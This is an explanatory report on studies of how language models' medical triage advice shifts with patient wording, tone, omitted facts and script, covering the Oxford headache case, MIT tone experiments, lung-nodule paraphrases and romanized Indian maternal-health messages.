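The Star prints both exchanges. GPT-4o's reply to the "terrible headache" message suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark, quiet room, fluids and painkillers, and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted. Its reply to the "worst headache ever" message listed meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain) and a brain hemorrhage as possible causes, and told the user to go to the emergency room or call emergency services.

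| | Message answered with rest at home | Message answered with emergency care |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | not mentioned | "suddenly", twice |
| Severity | "terrible" | "worst headache ever" |
| Neck | stiff, "can't look down" | stiff |
| Light | "hurts my eyes" | "cannot stand the light" |
| Concentration | not mentioned | "can't concentrate" |
| Request | none | asks what to do |

Only the two phrases about light are clearly paraphrases. The writer who got the wrong advice described the neck more specifically, because being unable to look down shows how stiff it was. "Terrible" and "worst ever" are harder to judge. Someone who often has migraines might call an ordinary attack terrible, but "worst ever" adds that this headache is worse than all the earlier ones, if the writer means it literally.

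The two messages differ in a clinical fact, the headache's onset. BMJ Best Practice's *Subarachnoid hemorrhage*, a reference for clinicians, opens its summary by stating that the condition presents as a sudden severe headache. A nurse who heard "suddenly" would have good reason to worry more about a hemorrhage. Both participants had read the same scenario, so the one who wrote "terrible headache" left out its most telling detail, the sudden onset.

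In their main text, Bean and colleagues call the messages "very similar" and present them as a case of inconsistent answers to inputs with similar meanings, but their note to the transcripts acknowledges that only one participant mentioned the sudden onset. In a summary on the research group's website, they give "suddenly" as an example of a word that dramatically changed a model's answer. Bean told the New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences". A doctor's assessment would also change if a patient said the headache began suddenly.

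The advice to rest was still a serious error. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is a well-known warning sign of meningitis, even if the pain began gradually, and GPT-4o named meningitis in its other reply. With no mention of a sudden onset, there was less reason to suspect a hemorrhage, which might justify a somewhat different answer, but staying at home wasn't safe. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* says the advice might kill the patient.

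The pair is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o undertriaged an incomplete message than that it changed its advice between paraphrases. The doctors agreed on a reference label for the full scenario, which doesn't establish what level they would have given either message alone. They would probably have sent both writers to hospital. If so, GPT-4o relied too heavily on one fact that one of the messages left out, which is a failure of clinical judgement, not just sensitivity to vocabulary.

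### Whether chance could explain the two answers

GPT-4o answered each message only once. If asked again about the "terrible headache" message, it may have been about equally likely to recommend rest or emergency care, or it may have recommended rest every time. Adam Mahdi, who led the research, told Science News that nobody knows why the change in description altered the response so much.

The researchers call the pair an extreme case. With ten scenarios and 600 responses per group, about 60 GPT-4o conversations would have dealt with the hemorrhage, which makes 1,770 possible pairs. A search through that many could turn up two opposite answers even if GPT-4o rarely gave bad advice on this scenario, so the example can't be used to estimate how often similar messages get opposite advice.

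Another part of the study gives some evidence that the opposite advice was not due to chance. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient and consulting one of the three models. They ran each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario ten times. In 26 of the 30, the simulated patient chose the correct urgency level either in all ten runs or in none.

These results are much more consistent than one would expect if random variation often changed the outcome. If each run had a 90% chance of giving the usual result, all ten runs would match in only about 35% of combinations, or roughly 10 of the 30. If the simulated patients phrased their complaints a little differently each time, the consistency also suggests that small rewordings usually made no difference.

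This evidence is indirect, though, because it concerns the level that the simulated patient finally chose, not the advice that the model gave. A combination with no correct answers could still have produced a mix of different wrong ones. The model may also have been more evenly split between possible answers for the short "terrible headache" message than it was in the simulated conversations. A direct check would be to send each message to the same model many times, then do the same after adding only "it came on suddenly" to the "terrible headache" version.

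Making the model less random would not necessarily have helped this patient. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, a simulation with 30 Japanese symptom vignettes and 60 invented personas, reports that undertriage of cases with warning signs persisted even when near-deterministic settings made the answers more reproducible. If GPT-4o's usual answer to the "terrible headache" message was to rest, a more consistent version would have given that advice more often.

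### What people left out

Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out why the conversations failed. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked.

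In one transcript, a participant told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. The scenario described gallstones, but the participant had left out where the pain was and how often it came, details that would have pointed to that diagnosis.

The count of 16 in 30 is a rough estimate, since a sample of this size is compatible with a true share from about 36% to 70%. It also refers to the information needed for a diagnosis, and a message too vague to separate two diseases can still show that the patient needs a hospital. The researchers counted incomplete opening messages in a random sample of conversations, including ones that ended well, whereas The Star reports that user error was behind about half of the mistakes.

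Some failures had the opposite cause, with the model giving too much attention to a detail the user supplied. In two conversations, the model expanded on a single incidental term, "pre-eclampsia" (a dangerous complication of pregnancy) in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. Noticing Saudi Arabia was reasonable, since a doctor might ask about recent travel, but the model followed that one detail instead of considering the whole complaint. In two more conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more details.

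Advising patients to tell the chatbot everything would not prevent both kinds of error. More information would have helped the person with gallstones, but in the other case the mention of Saudi Arabia led the model to focus too narrowly on that detail. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, similarly classes incomplete information as a human factor and narrow focus on one term as a fault of the model.

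Participants' questions also shaped the answers. Several people mainly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's replies could be. One participant appears to have deliberately withheld information to check the model's suggestions against it later. In a conversation about renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the user guided it to the right answer.

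The transcripts contain much stronger evidence about omitted facts than about word choice. Participants chose both their words and which facts to include, and nobody reworded a message while keeping its facts the same, so the study can't show how often rewording alone changes the advice. Its most famous example of a wording effect also largely reflects omitted facts.

Experts disagree about who should be responsible when a patient leaves out an important detail. In a longer version of the report that CNA published as *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the New York Times that it takes experience to know which details of a case to give the bot. Bean replied that the model may be partly responsible for knowing what to ask. Bean's position is more realistic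 for a public service, because the person with the headache had no way of knowing that its speed of onset mattered more than the light hurting their eyes, and people may tell a machine less than they would tell a doctor.

The participants were describing symptoms they had read about, so real patients may leave out different details. Someone who has just had the worst headache of their life might be more likely to mention how fast it started, or might be too ill to type more than a few words. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios lack the urgency and stress of a real emergency.

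### Why exam questions and simulated patients gave false comfort

Developers often test medical models on licensing exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used collection, that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. They compared each model's exam score on a condition with the results of participants who had used that model for the matching scenario. The exam score was higher than the participants' score for urgency levels in 26 of 30 comparisons, and higher than their score for naming conditions in all 30.

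The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the participants' results, so one cannot correct for the gap between them by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam score. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Some of the exam scores are imprecise, which would weaken any correlation. Only ten questions concerned subarachnoid hemorrhage and six concerned tinnitus, so a single question could move a score by 10 to 17 percentage points.

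A poor match is also unsurprising because an exam question offers a short list of options and contains the facts needed for the answer, selected by someone who knows which ones matter. The participant with the headache had to choose which facts to report without medical training. If a patient leaves out the word "suddenly", a model may miss a subarachnoid hemorrhage even if it can answer exam questions about the condition correctly.

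Simulated patients seem closer to reality because they hold a conversation, but they did better than people too.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the correct urgency level |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Human participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

On urgency, the simulated patients who talked with the models scored, on average, almost exactly the same as the models working alone, while real people who did so scored at least 12 percentage points lower.

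The simulations were also poor at identifying which scenarios people would find difficult. The researchers fitted a line relating simulated to human accuracy across the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, people did too. For urgency, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+, all with wide margins of error. These slopes are low partly because most simulated scores were 0% or 100%, while human scores are rarely that extreme. For naming conditions, however, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, in the same order, so the simulations had no detectable predictive value.

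This is probably because one model with one set of instructions played every patient. The instructions told GPT-4o to use lay language, keep its statements short and invent no symptoms. They did not make it forget the onset of a headache, fixate on stress or withhold a symptom as a test. Hundreds of people will vary in these habits far more than ten runs of the same program. A simulation can usefully repeat a known failure cheaply, but its designers must first know what people omit to include those omissions.

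Human judges of these conversations don't always agree either. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two expert raters assessed 12 of the Oxford conversations with an instrument designed to assess how doctors communicate with patients. When a model failed to respond, one rater considered it a technical problem and the other considered it "hostile" behaviour.

### Newer models

All three models in the experiment are now out of date. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had phased out the version in the study and that its current models were significantly better at health questions. According to the company's internal data, they are also about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. This could matter a great deal in the headache case, where asking "Did it start suddenly?" would have brought out the missing fact. But OpenAI's figure doesn't show whether the models ask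 the right question or whether users then choose the right care.

Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether people who use them will do any better. Their results justify that caution, since the older models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they worked alone. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) uses the Oxford results to argue that models are not ready for autonomous triage, because a licensing exam score can't guarantee that a model will reason safely with a patient who discloses only part of the story. The paper calls GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ "frontier" models, which they no longer were in July 2026. The argument about exam scores still holds, but the Oxford success rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current systems.

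In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) compare three contemporary models on patients' respiratory questions and check whether the answers stay the same when the questions are repeated. This can help separate run-to-run variation from other errors, but because the benchmark uses prepared questions, it can't measure what members of the public would have left out. Mahdi told Science News that he plans further studies of how people interact with these systems, in other languages and over time.

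## Rewriting patient messages in another tone: the MIT experiments

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have tried to separate the effect of wording from that of facts, which the Oxford experiment could not do. They took existing messages, changed the tone, the typing or the patient's gender while trying to keep the symptoms the same, and sent both versions to the same language models. Their first experiment appeared in 2025. In a second, which appeared in September 2026, they also showed the altered messages to physicians.

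### Nine changes to the same message

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took messages from two collections. One consists of health questions posted on the Reddit forum AskDocs, where verified clinicians reply. The other, OncQA, pairs GPT-4's summaries of fictional cancer patients with a question from each patient. The researchers removed cases in which the patient's sex matters medically, such as ovarian and prostate cancer, which left 147 posts and 61 cancer cases.

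The MIT researchers made nine altered versions of each message, partly to imitate patients a chatbot might serve badly, such as those with health anxiety, limited English or little experience with computers. In one message, a cancer patient reports a rash on her arms and legs and asks whether her treatment is causing it. The "colorful" version begins "Oh god" and asks if this is "really" a side effect. The "uncertain" version adds "I think", "perhaps", "maybe" and "I'm not sure". A small language model, Llama-3-8B, wrote these two versions and the two that change the patient's gender, while simple text-editing rules produced the other five.

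Four models replied to every version: GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a model specialised in medicine. They wrote free text, and Llama-3-8B then extracted the answers to three yes/no questions from each reply:

- Should the patient manage the problem at home?
- Should the patient come in to see a clinician?
- Should the patient get a medical resource, such as a blood test, a scan or a referral?

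The models ran three times on each message at a temperature of 0.7, high enough to produce different answers to identical text. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore measured how often the recommendation changed when they repeated the original message, and compared that rate with the rate for the altered versions. The table gives the difference in percentage points, averaged over the four models and both collections.

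| Change to the message | Manage at home | Visit | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typos at 3% of positions | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks for full stops | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Stray spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
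| All lowercase | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Every change made the advice on managing at home less stable, and colorful language had the largest effect on all three decisions. The results for lowercase letters and stray spaces are the clearest evidence of brittleness, because those changes carry no medical information, whereas colorful language might reflect the patient's distress. Those versions were also made without a language model, so there was no risk of one altering a symptom as it rewrote the message.

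The largest effects, though, were on whether to recommend managing at home, which is the most ambiguous decision. A patient can reasonably take a painkiller at home and also book an appointment, so a new recommendation to manage at home doesn't always mean less care. The effects on visits, which matter more for triage, were mostly between 1 and 3 points.

### Less care, and differences between women and men

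Gourabathina and colleagues also counted moves toward less care, such as dropping an earlier recommendation to see a clinician. Averaged over the nine changes, these moves increased by 4.6 percentage points for managing at home, 3.8 for visits and 1.0 for resources. Clinicians' answers provided reference labels for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the posts. Judged against those labels, the models wrongly told patients to manage at home 4.1 points more often after a change, and 5.9 points more often after the change to colorful language.

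In most versions, visit advice changed more often for women than for men, and the models more often stopped recommending a visit that a woman needed. Advice on managing at home changed more often for men, but the models wrongly told more women to manage at home. When messages contained stray spaces, the error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for women. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all gender markers, asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and grouped the messages by that guess.

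These gaps don't establish that the models treat a woman differently from a man with the same complaint, because the women and men in the collections have different complaints. The follow-up experiment, *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared accuracy for patients who were originally women with accuracy for patients who were originally men, before and after swapping their genders. It found no significant gap for most models and decisions. MedGemma-27B, however, was 8.5 points less accurate for the women than for the men. After the swap, when the women's cases described men, it was still 5.5 points less accurate on those cases. Most of that gap seems to come from the cases rather than the gender in the text.

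The 2025 experiment also tested diagnosis in simulated consultations based on 1,333 exam-style cases. Clinicians had written these cases, so the researchers left out the two tone changes and applied the other seven. Diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 points. The average loss was 7.6 points in a conversation of several turns and 7.5 when the model received the written case, so the figures don't support Gourabathina and colleagues' claim that conversation amplifies the problem. Oddly, accuracy fell by about the same amount whether the change was capital letters, typos or a swapped gender, which might mean that something other than the changes themselves lowered the scores.

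### The follow-up with ten physicians

The first experiment had clinicians' answers to the original messages but not to the altered ones, so it couldn't show whether a doctor would also have reacted to the new tone. *Sense and Sensitivity* includes this comparison. It contains 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases. Most of the cases are exam questions or dermatology cases, which the researchers altered only for gender. The 295 messages from AskDocs and OncQA also have colorful and uncertain versions. The tone results come from the 223 of these messages that physicians judged.

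Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience, most of them in family or internal medicine, made 7,356 annotations on 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians judged each scenario, and none saw two versions of the same case, so they couldn't repeat an earlier answer. The majority vote on each original message was the reference label for all its versions.

The researchers tested GPT-4o and four open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. Like the four models in the first experiment, all of them are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Each model answered the three yes/no questions three times per scenario, without writing advice first. The researchers took the majority answer, which reduces run-to-run variation.

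GPT-4o wrote the altered versions from instructions and worked examples. For the colorful tone, the instructions allow at most one or two words such as "really", "very" and "quite" per sentence, and forbid capitals and labels such as "URGENT". For the uncertain tone, they suggest "I think", "maybe", "possibly", "a bit" and "a little".

| Version | Description of the pain | Closing question |
|---|---|---|
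| Original | "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze?" | "Should I be worried?!" |
| Colorful | "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?" | "Should I be worried?!" |
| Uncertain | "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze?" | "I'm not sure if I should be worried?" |

These changes are much milder than the "wow" and "good heavens" of the first experiment. The colorful version adds only the word "really", in a place where few people would put it. Some of the permitted words also carry clinical meaning. "A bit of pain" is milder than "pain", and "very dizzy" is worse than "dizzy", so some altered messages may have changed the reported severity as well as the tone.

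### How much accuracy each change cost

On the original messages, GPT-4o matched the reference labels 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the individual physicians did (90.5%). Under the colorful tone, GPT-4o's agreement with the labels fell by 10.11 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.91. DeepSeek-R1-32B's agreement fell by more than 12 points under every kind of change.

MedGemma-27B lost at most 3.62 points, but its baseline accuracy was only 74.2%. A program that always gave the more common answer would score about 84% to 86% on these questions, so MedGemma's stability has little value. Llama-3.3-70B gives the more common answer too often, so its baseline accuracy drops from 89.7% to about 71% if yes cases and no cases count equally.

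Physicians lost accuracy too. The Reddit posts give the fairest comparison because physicians judged nearly all of the same 165 posts in all five versions. The table shows average accuracy across the three decisions, in percent.

| | Original | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Colorful | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 84.5 | 82.8 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
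| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1 | 78.2 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2 | 57.9 | 55.4 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5 | 70.3 | 67.7 | 64.2 | 67.9 |

The physicians scored 5 points lower on messages rewritten in the colorful tone, and GPT-4o scored about 10 points lower. The physicians' drop probably overstates their sensitivity to tone. Each physician's vote on an original message helped set that message's label, which raises the physicians' baseline score. On the altered versions, their answers were scored against labels that other physicians had set, so ordinary disagreement between doctors would lower their scores even if the tone had no effect on them. This would explain why their scores fell almost as much when the patient's gender was swapped. The models' answers weren't used to set the labels, so this effect can't explain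 why the models scored lower.

Qwen lost between 12 and 15 points on these posts whatever the change. Removing the patient's gender lowered GPT-4o's score nearly as much as the uncertain tone did. The models may be equally sensitive to gender and tone, or GPT-4o, which wrote all four altered versions, may have changed more than it was supposed to. The benchmark doesn't include a version that GPT-4o rewrote without changing tone or gender, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

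### Cases where the physicians did not change their answer

Some rewrites may have changed the clinical picture, in which case a model was right to change its answer. To account for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer was the same for the original and the altered message. They did this separately for each of the three decisions, excluding between 9% and 27% of the cases, depending on the decision and the type of change. They also recalculated the baseline on the remaining cases, so that both sides of the comparison used the same cases.

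The next table shows the change in accuracy on these cases, in percentage points. The first column averages all four types of change to the messages. The other two columns each cover one tone and average the results for the three decisions.

| | All four changes | Colorful only | Uncertain only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −3.9 | −5.9 |
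| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −14.8 | −16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −13.7 | −13.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −0.3 | +1.3 |

(The main text gives DeepSeek's loss on visits as 12.5 points. The detailed results average 22.5, and only that figure fits the overall loss of 14.2, so 12.5 looks like a misprint.)

GPT-4o's loss of 3.6 points includes the gender changes, so the figure to compare with its original loss of 10.11 points is 5.4, its loss for the colorful tone alone. Roughly half of the original loss therefore came from cases in which the physicians' majority had also changed. The labels in those cases still followed the original message, so a model that changed its answer along with the physicians would count as wrong. Qwen still had most of its loss after those cases were excluded.

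So the objection explains a good part of GPT-4o's result but little of Qwen's. One cancer patient, for example, had had difficulty and pain when swallowing for a week. The uncertain version says "some difficulty" and asks whether this is "likely" a side effect. The physicians recommended a visit and a test or referral for both versions. Four of the five models did so for the original but dropped both recommendations for the uncertain version. This change in wording seems too small to justify dropping the visit, even if "some difficulty" may be slightly milder.

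The physicians' gain of 0.8 points is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers selected cases in which the physicians' majority was stable. This made the physicians almost certain to look stable. If the researchers had kept only the cases in which GPT-4o gave the same answer, GPT-4o would have lost nothing. The check shows that models change their answers where physicians see no reason to, but it can't show how much more sensitive to tone models are than physicians. The unfiltered losses of 5 and 10 points on the Reddit posts are better evidence of that difference, despite the problem with the physicians' baseline.

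An unchanged majority also doesn't prove that two messages are clinically equivalent, as the researchers acknowledge. If all three physicians recommended a visit for the original message but only two did for the altered version, the case would still count as stable.

### What yes/no questions and machine-written messages leave out

Neither experiment measured how soon a patient needed care. A "yes" to the visit question covers a clinic, urgent care and the emergency department. If a calmer tone changed the model's recommendation from the emergency department to a routine appointment, the answer would still be "yes", and the experiment would record no change. The results therefore don't give a flip rate for urgency levels and may miss the most dangerous flips.

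Yes/no questions do have one advantage: if a model reverses its answer because of a hedge, the change is harder to defend. A change between neighbouring urgency levels may be defensible, but whether a patient should see anyone at all is a much coarser question, and the physicians in the second experiment agreed on it about 95% of the time for the original messages.

Both experiments also rely on altered messages that no patient wrote. Besides adding words like "really", a frightened person may put the symptoms in another order, repeat one several times, or forget to say when the problem began. Real differences in tone could therefore have larger effects than the experiments found, though some of these effects would come from missing facts. The second experiment's researchers list machine-written tone among their limitations and call for tests of wider variation in language and culture. Neither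 experiment covers a relative's reassurance or a message in another script, for instance.

*Sense and Sensitivity* reports accuracy, so it is the better source on whether changes in advice are mistakes. But accuracy can stay the same when recommendations change, because new errors and corrections can cancel out. The 2025 experiment counted changed recommendations directly, which makes it the better source on how often advice changes.

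### Too little care or too much

The two papers seem to report errors in opposite directions. Gourabathina and colleagues warn that altered messages lead models to recommend less care. *Sense and Sensitivity* reports that most models recommend unnecessary care more often than physicians do, and that altered messages often make this worse.

Much of this disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Two of the three measures in the 2025 paper include only moves toward less care, so they can't detect moves toward more. Those probably happened too, because colorful language produced an extra 12.9 points of changes in the advice on managing at home but only an extra 6.5 points of moves toward less care. Overall accuracy also stayed about the same, so the additional undertreatment must have come with corrections or fewer errors elsewhere. The researchers say their results show brittleness,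 and they don't claim that any change will reliably push the advice one way.

The second paper instead compares models' recommendations with those of physicians. A model can recommend too many tests overall and still, after a change in tone, stop recommending a visit that a particular patient needs. In several conditions, DeepSeek both recommended unneeded visits and tests and missed needed ones, whereas Qwen's errors about whether patients should manage at home tended more toward missed care.

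The experiments also had no models in common, and the models gave their advice in different formats. In 2025, they played a family doctor or an oncologist, considered whether they had enough information, and wrote a free-text answer. A reply that mostly reassured the patient and left out an appointment might have counted as reduced care. In 2026, the models had to answer yes or no to each question, so they couldn't skip the one about an appointment.

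The same tone can push the advice in opposite directions. The uncertain version of the swallowing message led models to stop recommending care. In another case, a patient blamed stomach pain, diarrhea and constipation on a "somewhat spicy" lunch, which the uncertain version changed to "possibly spicy". The physicians saw no need for tests or referrals in either version. All five models also recommended none for the original, but they all recommended a test or some other resource for the uncertain version.

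Making a model more cautious with every patient therefore wouldn't solve the problem. It might restore the appointment for the patient who can't swallow properly, but it would also send more people with an upset stomach for tests.

### Paraphrased descriptions of lung nodules

Paraphrase had a smaller effect in a study of lung scans. In *ConfTriage*, Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026) asked five models to judge which pulmonary nodules were malignant. These nodules are small spots in the lung, most of them benign. The models received a one-sentence description of each nodule instead of the scans. A program built the sentence from a fixed template, using the nodule's diameter, its location and radiologists' scores for eight features, such as the sharpness of its edge.

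The researchers then reworded the features while keeping their meaning, for instance writing "rounded" instead of "spherical". They also replaced each feature with its opposite to check that the models were using the features at all. The table gives each model's area under the curve for telling malignant nodules from benign ones.

| Model | Original sentence | Paraphrase | Features reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
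| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.820 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.907 | 0.897 | 0.870 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.870 | 0.828 | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.790 | 0.762 | 0.615 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.701 |

Three of the models barely changed, while GPT-4o-mini lost about 0.03 and Qwen about 0.04. In a separate test on one model, a freer rewording by Llama 3.1 8B lowered the figure from 0.907 to 0.874, and a version that avoided the most telling terms lowered it to 0.867. These losses are small, and the margins of error overlap.

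Islam and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the meaning of the features rather than to particular words. The last column partly supports this, since reversing the features made every model worse. But if the models had relied mainly on the features, reversing them all should have made the models rank benign nodules above malignant ones, pushing the figure below 0.5. It stayed at 0.6 or higher. The models were probably relying heavily on the diameter, which neither the paraphrase nor the reversal changed.

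A patient's message is much harder to paraphrase without changing its meaning than the nodule sentence. The nodule sentence always lists the same features in the same order, and radiologists have already chosen and scored those features. It has no tone, guesses at the cause or irrelevant details. "Rounded" and "spherical" are also closer in meaning than most of the words a patient might choose between. The correct answers came from radiologists' ratings of malignancy rather than biopsies, so both the sentence and the answer reflect how radiologists saw the same scan.

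The area under the curve can also miss the effects of a paraphrase, because it depends only on how a model ranks the nodules. If a paraphrase lowered every risk estimate by the same amount, the ranking and the area would stay the same, but some nodules would fall below the threshold for follow-up, and each of those would count as a flip in triage.

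## Maternal health messages in India written in two scripts

Many people in India type Hindi or Telugu in Latin letters, which is often quicker on a phone than a native-script keyboard. Changing the script keeps every word of a sentence, so it justifies a different triage answer even less than rewording the lung nodules did. Patients also choose the script themselves, whereas the MIT researchers altered their messages by machine. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) measured how the choice of script affects triage, using real messages to a maternal health service.

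Romanized text, which uses Latin letters instead of a language's own script, has no standard spelling. One message in the study reads "Baby ko goindice, Hogya", which mixes Hindi and English to say "the baby has jaundice" and spells "jaundice" by ear. Such mixing is common outside India too. *Prevalence of code mixing in semi-formal patient communication in low resource languages* (2019) describes mixed languages, contractions and irregular spellings in messages to MomConnect, a South African government service for mothers.

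### The messages and their labels

The messages came from a WhatsApp service run by an Indian nonprofit that the paper doesn't name. Pregnant women, mothers and other caregivers send questions, and medical staff reply. From about 133,000 conversations, the researchers sampled 3,156 messages in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. About 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu messages were romanized, compared with about 40% of those in Marathi and Nepali.

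Each model chose one of three labels:

- Emergency: the message describes, or could plausibly describe, a symptom that needs urgent care.
- Non-emergency: the concern clearly isn't urgent, such as a question about diet.
- Insufficient information: the message is too vague to tell.

The prompt listed emergency symptoms and instructed the model to prefer "emergency" to "insufficient information" when in doubt. It also instructed the model to treat any localized pain, even a headache, as an emergency.

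The paper's first version, from December 2025, took its reference labels from a majority vote of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-80B, which had access to the staff's reply as well as the message. All three were among the models under test, so the labels may have favored them. A later revision uses human labels. In a check on 200 messages, the annotators agreed with one another on 87.9% of the native-script messages and 87.1% of the romanized ones. This suggests that romanized messages are no more ambiguous than native-script ones to people who know these languages.

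### Results by model and language

The paper's main score, weighted F1, combines two measures for each label. Precision ($P$) is the share of messages given that label that deserved it. Recall ($R$) is the share of messages deserving the label that received it. The score for one label $c$ is

$$F1_c = \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}$$

and weighted F1 averages these scores in proportion to the number of messages that deserve each label. Emergency recall, the share of real emergencies that the model labelled as emergencies, needs separate attention, because a model can have a good overall score and still miss many emergencies.

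In the first version, all nine models scored lower on romanized text than on native script, even Sarvam, a model built for Indian languages. The drop varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 84.8 to 81.6 in Hindi, but from 78.6 to 61.4 in Marathi. The next table gives the revised results for two models, with the native-script figure before the romanized one.

| Language | GPT-4o: weighted F1 | GPT-4o: emergency recall | Qwen3-80B: weighted F1 | Qwen3-80B: emergency recall |
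|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82.6 / 79.9 | 75.4 / 70.1 | 82.0 / 77.8 | 78.5 / 64.9 |
| Kannada | 77.8 / 75.0 | 50.0 / 61.2 | 81.8 / 59.5 | 66.2 / 62.7 |
| Marathi | 68.6 / 64.9 | 38.6 / 52.4 | 67.4 / 55.9 | 44.0 / 54.8 |
| Nepali | 80.7 / 71.8 | 74.5 / 65.9 | 80.1 / 68.3 | 73.6 / 70.7 |
| Punjabi | 86.5 / 78.3 | 80.0 / 67.2 | 85.0 / 73.5 | 81.1 / 67.2 |
| Telugu | 81.5 / 73.1 | 64.9 / 58.3 | 77.6 / 66.6 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
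| All six | 78.5 / 75.9 | 60.6 / 64.3 | 78.2 / 70.5 | 65.4 / 63.9 |

The bottom row misleadingly shows GPT-4o with higher emergency recall on romanized text, although its recall was lower in four of the six languages. The reason is that the two groups contain different mixes of languages. Kannada and Marathi, in which GPT-4o missed at least half of the native-script emergencies, make up nearly half of the native-script messages. Hindi, one of its better languages, makes up about 40% of the romanized ones. The pooled F1 scores understate how much worse GPT-4o did on romanized text for the same reason.

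The instructions in the prompt mattered about as much as the script of the message. In a sample of 500 messages, GPT-4o found 53% of emergencies with a minimal prompt and 61% with the triage rules and symptom list. Adding labelled examples to the minimal prompt lowered the figure to 48%.

These models are now out of date, and newer ones may handle romanized text better. Script still affected accuracy in June 2026, when *Not Truly Multilingual* (2026) tested ten more recent models that work with both images and text. Their accuracy on identical tasks differed by up to 16% between the three scripts used for Punjabi. The tasks were visual puzzles rather than medical messages, so the results don't show how large the gap in triage would be.

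### Which way the errors went

Romanized text mainly made the models more likely to label messages as lacking information they actually contained. The models labelled 12.8% of non-emergencies "insufficient information" when the message was in native script and 25.2% when it was romanized. GPT-4o's explanations show the same pattern, with the words "not provide" appearing 204 times in its explanations for 575 wrong answers on romanized messages, but only 7 times in those for 1,199 correct answers.

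The models labelled a smaller share of emergencies "non-emergency" in romanized messages. That is the most dangerous error in this scheme, so "more undertriage" doesn't fully describe the effect of romanization. However, the different mix of languages may have contributed to the fall, and GPT-4o and Qwen both recognized fewer emergencies in romanized Hindi, Nepali, Punjabi and Telugu.

The harm from this depends on how the service handles messages labelled "insufficient information". If a nurse reads them immediately, an emergency among them may be delayed by only a few minutes. If they wait behind the messages marked as emergencies, the label has the same effect as undertriage. The extra non-emergencies with this label would also make that queue longer.

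### The same prompts in both scripts

A more basic weakness of the WhatsApp data is that different people wrote the native-script and romanized messages. People who type in Latin letters may be younger, write shorter messages or ask about different problems. If any of these differences made their messages harder to classify, the models would score lower on them even if the script itself had no effect.

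Khullar and colleagues therefore took 453 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of test conversations about health, and translated them into the six languages, writing each translation in both scripts. The complaint and the reference label were the same in both versions, so differences in patients or in the mix of languages could not explain a difference in scores. Romanization lowered scores by 5.4 points on average.

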